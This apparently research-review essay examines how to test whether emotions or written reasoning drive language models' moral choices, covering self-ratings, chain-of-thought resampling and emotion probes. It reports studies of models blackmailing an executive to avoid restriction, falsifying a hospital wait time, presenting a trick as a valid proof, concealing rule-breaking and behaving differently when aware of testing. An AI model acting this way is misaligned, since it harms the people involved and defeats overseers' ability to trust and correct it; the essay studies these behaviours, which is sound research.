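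The experimenters set the split, so they can attribute differences in ratings between splits to it, but they did not set the ratings. If a model's assessment of the same split varies from run to run, a harsher assessment may lead to both a lower rating and a decision to punish. The rating would then predict the decision, and the analysis would find a mediated effect, even if changing the rating would not have changed the decision. The model may also already be inclined to punish and choose a rating to match.

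Liu and colleagues also trained a classifier for each group to predict its decisions from four variables: how unfair the split was, what punishing cost, and the ratings of valence and arousal. They then used SHAP scores to divide each prediction among the variables. A variable's share reflects how much the prediction changes when its value is added, averaged over the different orders in which the four can be added. In people, unfairness had the largest share (34%), and valence had 21%. In o3-mini and R1, valence had the largest share, at 43% and 41%.

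These scores explain the classifier, which only imitates the model's decisions. Suppose a model punishes every unequal split, and gives every unequal split a valence of −60 and every equal split +50. Either the split or the rating then predicts its decisions perfectly. Liu and colleagues' classifier consists of 200 small decision trees, each of which can use only two of the four variables. A tree that has the rating but not the split will rely on the rating, so the rating gets much of the credit. Yet the model would punish the same splits if nobody had asked it for a rating.

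With models, though not with people, an experimenter could run a much better test by overwriting the model's rating, for example replacing −60 with +20, and then letting the model decide. If the model then punished less often, the written rating would be a driver of the decision.

### The effect of asking for a rating

Liu and colleagues had the models play the same game with and without requests for ratings, but did not manipulate the ratings themselves. Asking for ratings made punishment more likely in every group. They conclude that the models' decisions may arise from an intermediate emotional state and that the result rules out an association merely inherited from training text.

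The table compares this effect with the correlational results. The last column gives the increase in the log-odds of punishing. For each model, this is the effect in people plus the model's estimated difference from people. The values in the mediation column are negative because more generous splits lead to less punishment.

| | Correlation of valence with punishing | Mediated effect at average cost | Effect of asking for ratings |
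|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.19 | −0.028 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | −0.003 | 5.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | −0.005 | 2.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | −0.018 | 1.70 |
| o3-mini | −0.73 | −0.078 | 0.72 |

Asking a model to rate its emotions changed its punishments less when its ratings and punishments were more closely linked. Asking had the largest effect on GPT-3.5, although its ratings barely predicted its decisions and it reported negative emotions even after fair splits. If asking strengthened an emotion that already guided the decision, the opposite pattern would be more likely. It is possible that o3-mini was already acting on emotion, so asking added little, but then the effect of asking isn't evidence for the emotional explanation.

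Asking a model to rate its emotional reaction adds text to the prompt, and so does its rating. The request may make the model pay more attention to the unfairness. The model may also have learned from human writing that people who say they are outraged often act on it, and so choose whatever fits the number it wrote. The effect has an affective driver only if the request also activated something that functions as anger, and that state raised the chance of punishing. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

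Liu and colleagues ran a control on people to test whether an irrelevant task would have the same effect as rating emotions. While 76 participants rated their emotions, another 66 solved simple sums and reported the answers by clicking on the same kind of grid. The emotion ratings raised how often people punished, but the sums did not change it. The direct comparison between the groups seems to treat 1,420 decisions by 142 people as independent, which would overstate its precision. A description of the model prompts mentions a maths version, but Liu and colleagues report results from this control only for people. The models' increase could therefore come from being asked for any numbers before the decision, not specifically for emotion ratings.

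### Whether a rating measures a state

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared models' ratings of their own states with their internal activity. They trained probes, which estimate from a model's activations how strongly a concept is present, for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. Eight small and mid-sized models each held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9, then deleted the question so that it would not affect later turns.

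The ratings had little to do with the state before the question. Over the conversation, average ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the corresponding probe scores fell. Where a probe and a rating were positively and significantly associated, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings when measured before the question and 13.6% just after it. Asking for a rating moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point in a conversation that continued normally. Asking about the length of the model's last answer moved it just as much.

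That last result makes the missing maths control more important. If a question with no emotional content can shift a model's apparent emotional state this much, comparing a model asked about emotion with one asked nothing can't isolate the effect of emotion.

When Martorell and Bianchi steered a model along the direction for a concept, its rating for that concept moved as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept. The models therefore seem to use emotion-related information to choose a number, but most ratings were not specific to the concept in the question. A rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own concept in only 9 of the 32 combinations. A model's ratings of its own state were also related to its ratings of the user's state almost as closely as to its ratings of "the assistant".

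These results may not carry over to the punishment game. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models could not reason before answering, and the probes did not cover anger. The measurement taken after the question may also partly reflect the number the model was about to give. Still, ratings did not become more specific to the right state as models grew larger.

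Wording that changes nothing about the task can also affect self-ratings. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), models rated their own state each time they used a software tool. One tool's description promised relief, and another's was neutral. Models used the relief tool more often, and the paper concludes that models' accounts of themselves depend on such wording. In one condition, the models were told that words such as "strain" and "equilibrium" were cosmetic and that they should rate only their progress on the task.

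Having a model rate its anger may create the anger that the rating appears to report, and that anger could then affect the model's decision. This effect would explain only decisions that follow a request for a rating. A researcher who wants to know whether anger drives a model's ordinary decisions should therefore treat the rating as part of the experiment.

### Reasons given before and after a decision

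In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) asked models for reasons instead of feelings. They wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two people or groups. The groups differed in age, gender, fitness or social status, and some differed in size. The models gave their reasons before deciding in one condition and after in the other.

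Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the reasons into 16 kinds. Eight counted as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or saving people who will contribute most in future. The other eight counted as deontological, such as treating everyone equally, obeying the law or protecting the vulnerable. Each model's score was the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones.

Reasons given before the decision had an average score of 0.052, which means about 53% were consequentialist, and reasons given after it had an average score of 0.230, or about 62%. The earlier reasons were therefore more deontological than the later ones, but they were roughly balanced on average. They leaned deontological in dilemmas about gender (−0.143) and, slightly, social status (−0.042).

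Models that reasoned before deciding gave more deontological reasons than models that decided first, but they made more consequentialist choices. When the groups were unequal in size, models that reasoned first chose to save the larger group more often, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group. Models that decided first scored 0.64.

The way reasons are classified explains some of this. "Every life has equal value" counts as deontological, but it is also a good reason to save five people over one, and models that used it more before deciding also saved the larger group more often. A model that saves one doctor over five criminals will probably cite the doctor's future contributions, which counts as consequentialist. Rewarding someone's past contributions also counts as consequentialist, though it has little to do with outcomes. The labels show which considerations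 a model mentions, but they are a poor guide to how it trades off lives.

Samway and colleagues suggest that models that decide first rely on learned associations with people's characteristics, then justify the decision on consequentialist grounds. This resembles Haidt's picture of reasoning as a lawyer defending intuitive judgements. A reason written after the answer can't have caused it, but it could still accurately describe what did.

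The experimenters controlled the order, so their results show that asking for reasons first changes decisions. They don't show which reasons mattered, or whether any did, because no condition had models write something irrelevant first. Samway and colleagues also found that the mix of reasons a model gave before deciding was a better predictor of its tendency to save the larger group than the mix it gave afterwards. They take this as a sign that the earlier reasons are more faithful, but acknowledge that they cannot establish causality. The comparison is between models, which also differ in their training.

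### Whether stated reasons match choices

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked whether models act on the reasons they give. They collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. Other language models rated the reasoning in each answer on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral development, which runs from avoiding punishment to universal ethical principles. About 86% of the answers reached the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% of people in the researchers' baseline.

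The models' stated reasoning was strongly associated with their choices overall (Cramér's V of 0.61, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). But in some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, high-stage reasoning accompanied choices that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of lower stages. The researchers call this "moral decoupling" and suggest that alignment training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself.

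The mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. In his best-known dilemma, a man considers stealing a drug to save his wife. A person at any stage might argue for or against the theft, so the choice alone doesn't clearly indicate a stage. Kasat and colleagues also recognise that behaviour alone cannot prove their explanation.

A match between stated reasons and a choice would not show that the reasons caused the choice either. Someone who rationalises well gives reasons that fit the decision, so we would also expect a strong association if the reasons came after it.

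*Principled Under Pressure* uses the model's own judgement as the standard, so it doesn't need to sort reasons into stages. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. A bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers, requires a wait below 30. When the researchers described Dana in the third person and asked what she should do, Ai2's OLMo-3 said she should record the true figure. When they put the model in Dana's place and asked it to answer with only a letter, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

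The model made choices it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios selected for how strongly they tempted it. It reasoned in writing before judging but not before choosing, so the gap between judgement and choice reflects both the effect of acting and the effect of answering immediately. Still, the considerations in a model's stated judgement may not determine its action.

### Cutting short and editing the reasoning

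Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning drives its answer by interrupting the reasoning and forcing an answer, replacing some or all of the reasoning, or switching it off.

In *Principled Under Pressure*, thinking about the stakes reduced violations more than restating the situation at the same length without evaluating it. The researchers forced an answer after at most 512 tokens, so the experiment also shows the effect of interruption. Llama-3.1 usually finished within that limit, but even 64 tokens of thinking about the stakes lowered the probability of the violating choice by about 20 percentage points compared with the restatement.

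OLMo-3 finished its reasoning in only 8% of runs, so its results mostly reflect unfinished reasoning. Thinking about the stakes reduced the probability of a violation by 7.7 points compared with the restatement. Cutting off a text can itself affect an answer, and when the researchers also cut off the restatement, the probability of a violation rose by 3.4 points. Against this fairer control, thinking about the stakes reduced the probability by 11.2 points. In a small check with 16 scenarios, giving OLMo-3 up to 2,048 tokens changed its decision in four.

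To test what this reasoning favours, the same researchers wrote 270 scenarios in which following a written approval rule would let a loss fall on an absent third party, and openly breaking the rule would prevent it. Reasoning about the stakes moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B towards following the rule. Llama-3.1 moved much less, and mostly towards contacting the person who could give approval, which would not prevent the loss in time. Deliberation in these models therefore did not generally favour better outcomes. Dual-process theory, which holds that more controlled thinking makes people's verdicts more consequentialist, would predict the opposite if applied to these models.

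Replacing the reasoning can have a much larger effect. For *MoReBench* (2025), human experts wrote arguments for both possible actions in 30 moral cases. Depending on the model, it switched in 80.7% to 92.3% of cases after an argument against its original choice, but in only 1.3% to 9.3% after an argument for it. Experts wrote both arguments, so the content clearly mattered. This shows that a complete argument supplied by an experimenter can determine the choice, but the model's own reasoning may only elaborate a choice that the dilemma had already fixed.

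In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) stay closer to what a model would write by itself. They delete a sentence from the model's reasoning, let the model continue from that point many times, and compare the answers. Models often restate a deleted idea later, so the researchers keep resampling until it no longer appears in the rest of the reasoning.

Macar and colleagues applied the method to a scenario in which a model can blackmail an executive. The model's reasoning sometimes includes statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like evidence of something that functions like fear. In four models, these statements were easy to remove, and doing so had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had larger effects. They conclude that the self-preservation statements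 are mostly rationalisations.

This is good evidence that the sentences weren't drivers, but it isn't evidence against self-preservation itself. The prompt still described the threat, and the model may have represented it without mentioning it, just as a person can be frightened without saying so.

The method also revealed a problem with simpler edits. Macar and colleagues added sentences that discouraged blackmail, such as expressions of doubt, to the reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from another context had little effect on the final decision, while sentences the model could plausibly have produced at that point sometimes eliminated blackmail. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the nearby text in about 25% of cases, compared with 11% for resampled ones. A model may therefore ignore an inserted sentence because it is unnatural in that context,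 so experimenters shouldn't conclude that the model's reasoning has no influence.

### Reasons that work and causes they leave out

A model's written reasoning can drive its answer even when an unmentioned factor drives the reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 cases in which the model chose that answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first part of the reasoning into a new prompt without the hint and let the model continue.

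The more of the reasoning researchers copied, the more often the model reached the wrong answer. Usually no single sentence was responsible. The hint seems to have influenced many small decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, and its influence remained in the resulting text. An affective driver could work the same way, and the desperation direction that made Claude cheat while its reasoning stayed composed may be an example.

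Hiring decisions show that a model's stated reasons can affect a value-laden choice while leaving out another cause. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, changing only the name on the résumé to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. They picked eight résumés on which the model's answers varied. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified pushed the decision towards "no", but the name affected how likely the model was to write such sentences. Testing only the reasoning would correctly show that the model weighed qualifications, but would miss the name's influence on which qualifications it mentioned.

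The written reasoning can therefore be a deliberative driver even if an affective driver acted earlier in the process. To find the earlier driver, a researcher has to change the suspected cause, such as a name or an emotional detail, and test how much of its effect passes through the text. One direct way to do this is to copy the reasoning into a prompt without that cause, as Macar and colleagues did.

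### Switching reasoning off as mental load

Many models let a user turn written reasoning on or off, which looks like a convenient counterpart to varying mental load in people. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) compared the two modes in Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model judged 100 scenarios three times in each mode and named the ethical theory behind its answer.

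Turning reasoning on changed the majority verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios, and the theory the model named in 9% to 19%. Madur concludes that reasoning changes a model's stated rationale more often than its verdict. But answers also varied across three runs with the reasoning setting unchanged: verdicts on up to 7 scenarios, and the named theory on 4 to 22. The figures are not strictly comparable, because majority votes are more stable than single answers, but much of the apparent change in rationale could be ordinary inconsistency.

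The modes also differed across companies. With reasoning on, Claude wrote an average of 33 reasoning tokens, about a sentence or two, while Qwen3.5 wrote 2,639. Gemini's lowest setting still allowed some reasoning. A small effect in Claude may therefore mean only that the model hardly reasoned in either condition.

Asking a model to reason more may not make it do so either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) measured susceptibility to cognitive biases, which are not moral judgements, at different reasoning limits. Raising the limit lengthened Claude's reasoning but did not expand the range of reasoning in the other models. No model became reliably less biased as it wrote more. GPT-5.1 became slightly more biased, but it wrote at most about 225 tokens, so its result mainly compares no reasoning with a little. Researchers should report how many tokens a model wrote, much as psychologists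 check whether a memory task burdened their participants.

Even if a setting does remove all written reasoning, it differs from mental load. The model has no second task competing for its attention. It can't build on intermediate text, but the computation inside its layers continues as usual. A model trained to reason before answering may also behave oddly without reasoning. In *Principled Under Pressure*, GPT-OSS-20B's answer without reasoning matched its own sampled answer in only 69% of cases, or 77% when the sampled answer also came without reasoning.

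Samway and colleagues' results show how misleading the analogy could be. Models saved the larger group more often when they reasoned before deciding, as dual-process theory would predict if deciding first were a form of cognitive load. But the car dilemmas are closer to flipping a switch than to pushing someone by hand, so the theory would not predict a strong emotional response for reasoning to overcome. Better arithmetic would also explain the result.

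Interrupting a model's reasoning resembles a deadline more closely than switching the reasoning off does, provided that the control text is interrupted in the same way. To imitate mental load, an experimenter could make the model keep a running count of digits in the same text in which it considers a dilemma. The experimenter could then use difficult non-moral problems to test whether counting impairs the model's reasoning. If it does, and the moral verdicts stay the same, written deliberation probably has little influence on those verdicts.

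## Reading emotion from a model's internal activity

Asking a model to rate its anger can change the state being rated. Researchers with access to a model's activations can avoid this by reading them while the model works on something else, much as neuroscientists can scan a person's brain without asking any questions. In the most detailed attempt so far, Sofroniew and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and built a probe for each of 171 emotions.

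### Extracting an emotion vector

The researchers started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 story topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 paragraph-length stories for every combination of emotion and topic, 205,200 in total. The prompt told it to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and thoughts, and never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym. A probe built from these stories is therefore unlikely to be just detecting the word "afraid".

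The researchers then ran each story through the same model and recorded the activations at every layer. They averaged each story's activations over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged the results over all 1,200 stories about the same emotion, which gave one list of numbers per emotion at each layer.

Such a list mostly reflects what all the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of English fiction. The researchers subtracted the average over all 171 emotions to isolate each emotion. Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If the stories about fear averaged (7, 5) and all the stories together averaged (4, 4), the difference for fear would be (3, 1). Every emotion appears with every topic, so the topics largely cancel out too.

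Some of the remaining difference had nothing to do with emotion, so the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and computed their principal components, the directions along which those activations vary most. They removed enough of these components from each emotion's list to account for half the variance in the neutral text. In the example, (3, 1) would become (3, 0) if neutral text varied mainly in the second number. This step reduced word-to-word fluctuations, but the main findings held without it.

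The result is an emotion vector, which can be used as a probe. The reading is higher when the model's current activation points more closely in the vector's direction. Most published readings come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

Sofroniew and colleagues note that the same method could extract many concepts besides emotions, and they don't claim that emotions are represented more strongly than states such as hunger or physical soreness.

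### Testing what the vectors respond to

To check that the vectors respond to meaning, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 messages that each imply an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog died that morning after fourteen years together. In another, someone is breaking into the user's flat and the user's phone is almost dead. They measured the vectors at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, and found that the vectors responded strongly to their matching scenarios. The "loving" vector responded to all 12, which they interpret as a tendency to answer with empathy.

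Another test used messages that were nearly identical except for a number. In the Tylenol message, the early layers showed no consistent difference between a safe and a dangerous dose, so the later layers' response to danger was not a reaction to the number itself.

The vectors also resemble human emotions in how they relate to one another. The researchers computed the principal components of the 171 vectors and compared them with human ratings of the 45 emotions that also appear in an older psychological study. The first component correlated at 0.81 with valence (how pleasant people rate an emotion), and the second at 0.66 with arousal (how intense they rate it). Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since even simple numerical representations of words might show a similar structure.

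These checks give good reason to think that the vectors respond to a passage's emotional meaning, but they were easy tests because each message was written to evoke one strong emotion. A moral dilemma may involve a victim's terror, a rescuer's guilt and a reader's disgust at once, and the study did not test whether the probes can tell these apart.

### Preferences and blackmail

A probe for an emotion is more interesting if its readings correlate with the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the two activities in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

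In separate prompts, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and took the 171 readings on the words that name it. The "blissful" reading correlated with the Elo score at 0.71 and the "hostile" reading at −0.74. (Artificially strengthening these vectors also moved the preferences in the expected direction.)

The correlations are too large to be flukes of searching through 171 probes, but they don't show that the model weighs its own bliss or hostility when it chooses. The list of activities deliberately included unsafe and unpleasant ones. Defrauding the elderly is a hostile act, so a vector for hostility should respond to it, and post-training teaches the model to avoid such requests. Together these could produce a correlation even if the model weighed no feelings of its own. Correlations within a single category, such as the harmless activities alone, would be more informative.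 The prompt also asked about feelings, and Martorell and Bianchi found that a question can shift a probe reading considerably.

The link with pleasant emotion may not be general either. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report on a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that report, probe readings on preferred tasks correlated with arousal (0.35 to 0.43, depending on the model) but inconsistently with valence (−0.14 to 0.22). Anthropic concluded that the probes were picking up engagement more than pleasure.

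The comparison most relevant to misconduct used a blackmail test. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's emails and learns that Kyle, the executive about to restrict it, is having an affair. The final version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone because it was too aware of being tested, so Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier snapshot. They wrote six versions of the scenario and ran each 50 times.

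Versions that led to more blackmail tended to produce higher "desperate" readings and lower "calm" readings. This pattern was already present while the model processed the scenario and at the fixed opening of its reply, before the 50 runs diverged. The relationship was imperfect. In some replies with very low "calm" readings, Alex told the whole company about the affair without threatening Kyle, which did not count as blackmail.

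Each version has a single reading before the reply begins, so this part of the evidence consists of six data points. The versions also differ in their text. A version that leaves Alex with fewer options will describe a more desperate situation and also give Alex more reason to use the affair, so the desperation reading and the blackmail rate would rise together even if the represented desperation had no effect on the choice. And because the reading is the same in all 50 runs of a version, it can't explain why some of them end in blackmail and others don't.

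### Whose emotion the probe picks up, and for how long

In one blackmail transcript, the "desperate" reading rose sharply when the model processed an email in which Kyle begs a colleague to keep the affair secret. It was high again later, as Alex reasoned about what to do in the seven minutes before the restrictions took effect. The same vector responded to Kyle's desperation in the first case and Alex's in the second, so an average over the transcript would mix the two.

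The position of a reading helps to show which character's emotion it reflects. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's feelings differ from those expected in the reply, such as one from someone who has had chest pains for weeks and is sure they are nothing. Readings at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation (0.11) with readings at the colon before the reply. The colon readings predicted the readings during the reply much better (0.87, compared with 0.59 for the end of the user's message). A researcher studying a moral verdict should therefore take readings just before the verdict, since readings taken during the dilemma may reflect the victim's emotions.

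The vectors mostly follow the passage the model is processing or about to write, but earlier text also affects them. When a user wrote about an anniversary party, the "happy" reading in the later layers was lower throughout that sentence if the previous sentence said their marriage had been going badly than if it said the marriage had been going well. But this reflects an interpretation of the party in light of the marriage, not a mood that persists whatever the subject.

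The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state. They generated dialogues in which a preamble gives a character an emotion that the character then expresses, hides or has no occasion to show. They then trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activations. Guessing among the 15 emotions would be right 6.7% of the time. The classifier was right 39% of the time when the conversation was on a neutral topic and 83% when the character was discussing other people.

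The classifier's results on ordinary documents weaken the case that those figures show a hidden mood. The passages with the highest readings had little emotional content, and the readings were very low overall. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form that these methods miss.

### Replications on open models

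Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, so replications have used models whose parameters anyone can download. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied the same method to the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has had no post-training. As in the original study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories, but Hollowell had it write a new set of 205,200.

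The first principal component again correlated with human ratings of pleasantness, at 0.72 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.85). The second correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.67, almost exactly as in Claude. However, Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because the correlation appeared only in the later layers and only when the analysis included all 171 emotions.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and varied which of the two wrote the stories. Valence reached correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. These are the best results across all layers and both sets of stories, whereas the figure for Claude comes from a layer at a standard depth, so the comparison flatters the small models a little. Arousal depended on the author. With stories by Gemma, the correlation reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in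 Gemma, but with stories by Apertus it never exceeded 0.21 in either. Part of what an emotion vector captures is therefore the way a particular writer portrays emotion.

The choice of layer also matters. In Apertus, valence became the main component only in the second half of the network. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaked early and then faded, and had almost disappeared by the middle with one set of stories. A researcher who read Gemma's activity two-thirds of the way through the network, as the Claude study did, could easily conclude that Gemma has no valence axis.

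Other results from Hollowell's study suggest that a reading averaged over a passage is more trustworthy than a peak on a single word. Hollowell ran the vectors over 47,274 ordinary documents and found the token with the highest reading for each vector. For 52.6% of the vectors, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". This was better than chance, since random directions peaked on such tokens 66% of the time. But in the 148 top-ranked documents that contained the emotion's own name, the peak fell on that word only nine times. The surrounding passages usually fit the emotion.

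Gemma also failed the strictest version of the 12-scenario test, because the vector with the highest reading was never the right one. After Hollowell corrected for each vector's usual level, the right emotion was among the top 15 in all 12 cases. Hollowell thought of this correction only after the failure and treats the result as a clue rather than a finding. The readings came from the end of the user's message, which was a weak position in Claude too.

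Neither replication tested whether the vectors affect behaviour. The replications support the claim that emotion concepts are arranged similarly in different models, but this does not show that emotion influences the models' judgements.

### Reasoning backwards from a reading

In one transcript that Sofroniew and colleagues examined, a user asks for features that would make young, low-income players spend more on a game with chance-based mechanics. The "angry" reading stays high while the model lists how this would exploit people, then falls as it refuses and offers other help. This pattern alone does not show that the model refused out of anger, though the refusal looks like a moral judgement made in anger.

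The researchers found the example by looking at the 50 transcripts with the highest readings for each vector, so it doesn't show how often refusals come with anger. The conclusion would be shaky even for a transcript picked at random, because it is a reverse inference, like the one from active brain regions to emotion in Greene's first scanning study. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) showed how to calculate the strength of such an inference.

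Poldrack used Bayes' rule. Let A be the observed activity and C the mental process that supposedly caused it:

P(C given A) = P(A given C) × P(C) / [P(A given C) × P(C) + P(A given not C) × P(not C)]

To infer the process from the activity, one needs to know how often the activity occurs when the process is present, which is P(A given C), how often it occurs without the process, and how likely the process was before the activity was observed.

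Poldrack's example was Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe long associated with language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, he found the region active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19%) and 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8%). If a comparison is initially as likely to involve language as not, activity in the region raises the probability that it does from 0.50 to only 0.69.

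The ratio of the two percentages is the Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds. Here it is about 2.3, and by convention anything below 3 is weak evidence. The starting probability matters just as much. In the database, 27% of all comparisons involved language, compared with 45% of the 365 that activated Broca's area.

Pessoa (2014), in *Understanding brain networks and brain organization*, points out that Broca's area was a favourable case because it has long been associated with language. Most brain regions take part in many functions, and most functions involve many regions. The regions in Greene's study are a harder case than Broca's area.

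The same calculation applies to a probe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that horror drives 30% of a model's verdicts on some set of dilemmas, and that a probe for horror fires in 80% of those verdicts and 40% of the others. Out of 1,000 verdicts, we would expect the following.

| | Probe fires | Probe silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror drove the verdict | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Something else drove it | 280 | 420 | 700 |
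| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

When the probe fires, the probability that horror drove the verdict is 240/520, or 46%. Although the probe detects most horror-driven verdicts, a verdict on which it fires is still slightly more likely to have another cause. The probe is more informative when it doesn't fire, since the probability then falls from 30% to 12.5%.

For sacrificial dilemmas, the false-alarm rate may be higher than the guess of 40%. A model that reads the bridge case will probably represent something like horror whether it applies a rule, counts lives or repeats the usual answer, so a probe could fire in nearly every case. If the probe fires equally often whatever drove the verdict, the Bayes factor is 1 and the reading is no evidence about the cause, even if it detects horror accurately.

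### Situations that resemble emotions

False alarms could also have a more systematic source. Peiris argues that the vectors may respond to kinds of situation that people describe in emotional language. For example, a model might represent something like "few options left, under pressure", and the "desperate" vector would respond to this because human writers usually make characters in that position desperate. The situation would then drive the behaviour, and the emotion vector would be a proxy for the situation. All 171 vectors come from stories about emotions the researchers chose, so the method couldn't reveal a more important dimension that has no emotional name.

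Peiris's main example comes from the report on Claude Mythos Preview. As the model genuinely tried to complete an impossible proof, its "desperate" reading rose. The reading fell when the model settled on a trivial trick and rose briefly when it doubted the trick. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" readings then replaced it as the model presented its incorrect result. Peiris considers satisfaction with an incorrect proof anomalous if the vectors track functional emotions, but natural if they track whether the model has a way forward.

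This example doesn't separate the two views well. People are also relieved when they find a way out, including a dishonest one, and satisfied with proofs they wrongly believe are finished. If one function of emotion is to interpret a situation, as Goldenberg and Gross argue, a functional emotion should change when the situation appears to change.

Peiris also proposes a better test, which is to apply the emotion probes to the report's episodes in which the model concealed that it had broken a rule. Anthropic analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoder features, which are patterns that a second network learns from the activations without a list of concepts chosen in advance. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, but the report gives no emotion readings for them. If the emotion probes showed little change while the concealment features were strong, something other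 than the 171 emotions would have caused the concealment. That would be an important limit on emotion probes as a warning system. It wouldn't show that desperation is a mere proxy in the other episodes, since different kinds of misconduct can have different causes.

For moral verdicts, the rival explanation to "horror" is a concept like "a person is about to be killed". Researchers could extract a vector for that concept the same way they extract emotion vectors. They could then write some stories in which someone faces death but the narration is calm, and others in which a character is horrified by something harmless, and check which vector correlates with the verdict.

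### Information that a model holds but does not use

Even if a probe for horror were perfect and fired only when the model represented horror, the horror might play no part in the verdict. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between information that an observer can decode from a system and information that the system uses in its later computations. A probe shows only that the information can be decoded.

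Neuroscientists encountered this problem earlier. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Grootswagers and colleagues could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system. Only some of those representations predicted how people categorised what they saw.

Artificial networks behave similarly. According to Hu and colleagues, Ravichander and colleagues found in 2021 that language models encode properties of sentences even when their training task doesn't require them. Elazar and colleagues found that year that how accurately a probe recovers a property is a poor guide to how much that property affects the model's behaviour.

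There are good reasons to expect a language model to contain emotional information it doesn't use. Pretraining trains the model to predict all kinds of text, and a victim's terror helps predict what the victim will say next, whether or not it affects a "yes" or "no" answer. Some of the information is present before the first layer runs. Hollowell built emotion vectors from Gemma's embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each token at that stage, and their main component already correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.48. Arousal was mostly absent from the embeddings (0.18), so the later layers do compute something new about it, but this doesn't show what the model does with the result.

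A probe can also compute part of the information it appears to find in the model's activity. This probably happened with the classifier that seemed to detect hidden moods. Averaging and subtracting, the method used for the emotion vectors, is less prone to this error than training a classifier.

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues recommend removing or changing the information and seeing whether the later computation changes as predicted. That takes steering or ablation, and probes can't replace either. But probes take little compute and can run on every answer a model gives, so it is worth asking how much their readings can be improved.

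### Getting more out of a probe

Selectivity is the most obvious thing to improve. In the invented example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 40% to 10% would raise the probability that horror drove the verdict from 46% to 77%. Poldrack found that smaller brain regions were more selective. The Bayes factor for language was 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide in Broca's area, compared with 1.7 for one 40 mm wide.

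For a model, the equivalent is a vector that separates horror from neighbouring emotions, which existing vectors can do only to a limited extent. In Gemma, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" point in almost the same direction (their cosine similarity is 0.987, where 1 means identical). Hollowell took the 20 highest-scoring passages for each of 16 fear-related vectors and found only 72 distinct peaks among the 320, many of them descriptions of racing hearts. Separating fear from neighbouring emotions may be less useful than separating it from danger, injury and death, which a dilemma will mention anyway.

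Using several probes together might also help, as Poldrack suggests for networks of brain regions. Pessoa expects networks to reduce the problem but not solve it, because they also take part in more than one function.

The second need is better base rates. Poldrack later wrote that base rates of activation had long been hard to obtain for the brain. They are easy to obtain for a model, since a researcher can run a probe over millions of ordinary sentences in an afternoon. Hollowell did this and found that all 171 vectors gave higher readings on their own stories than on natural text, by at least one standard deviation and typically by two.

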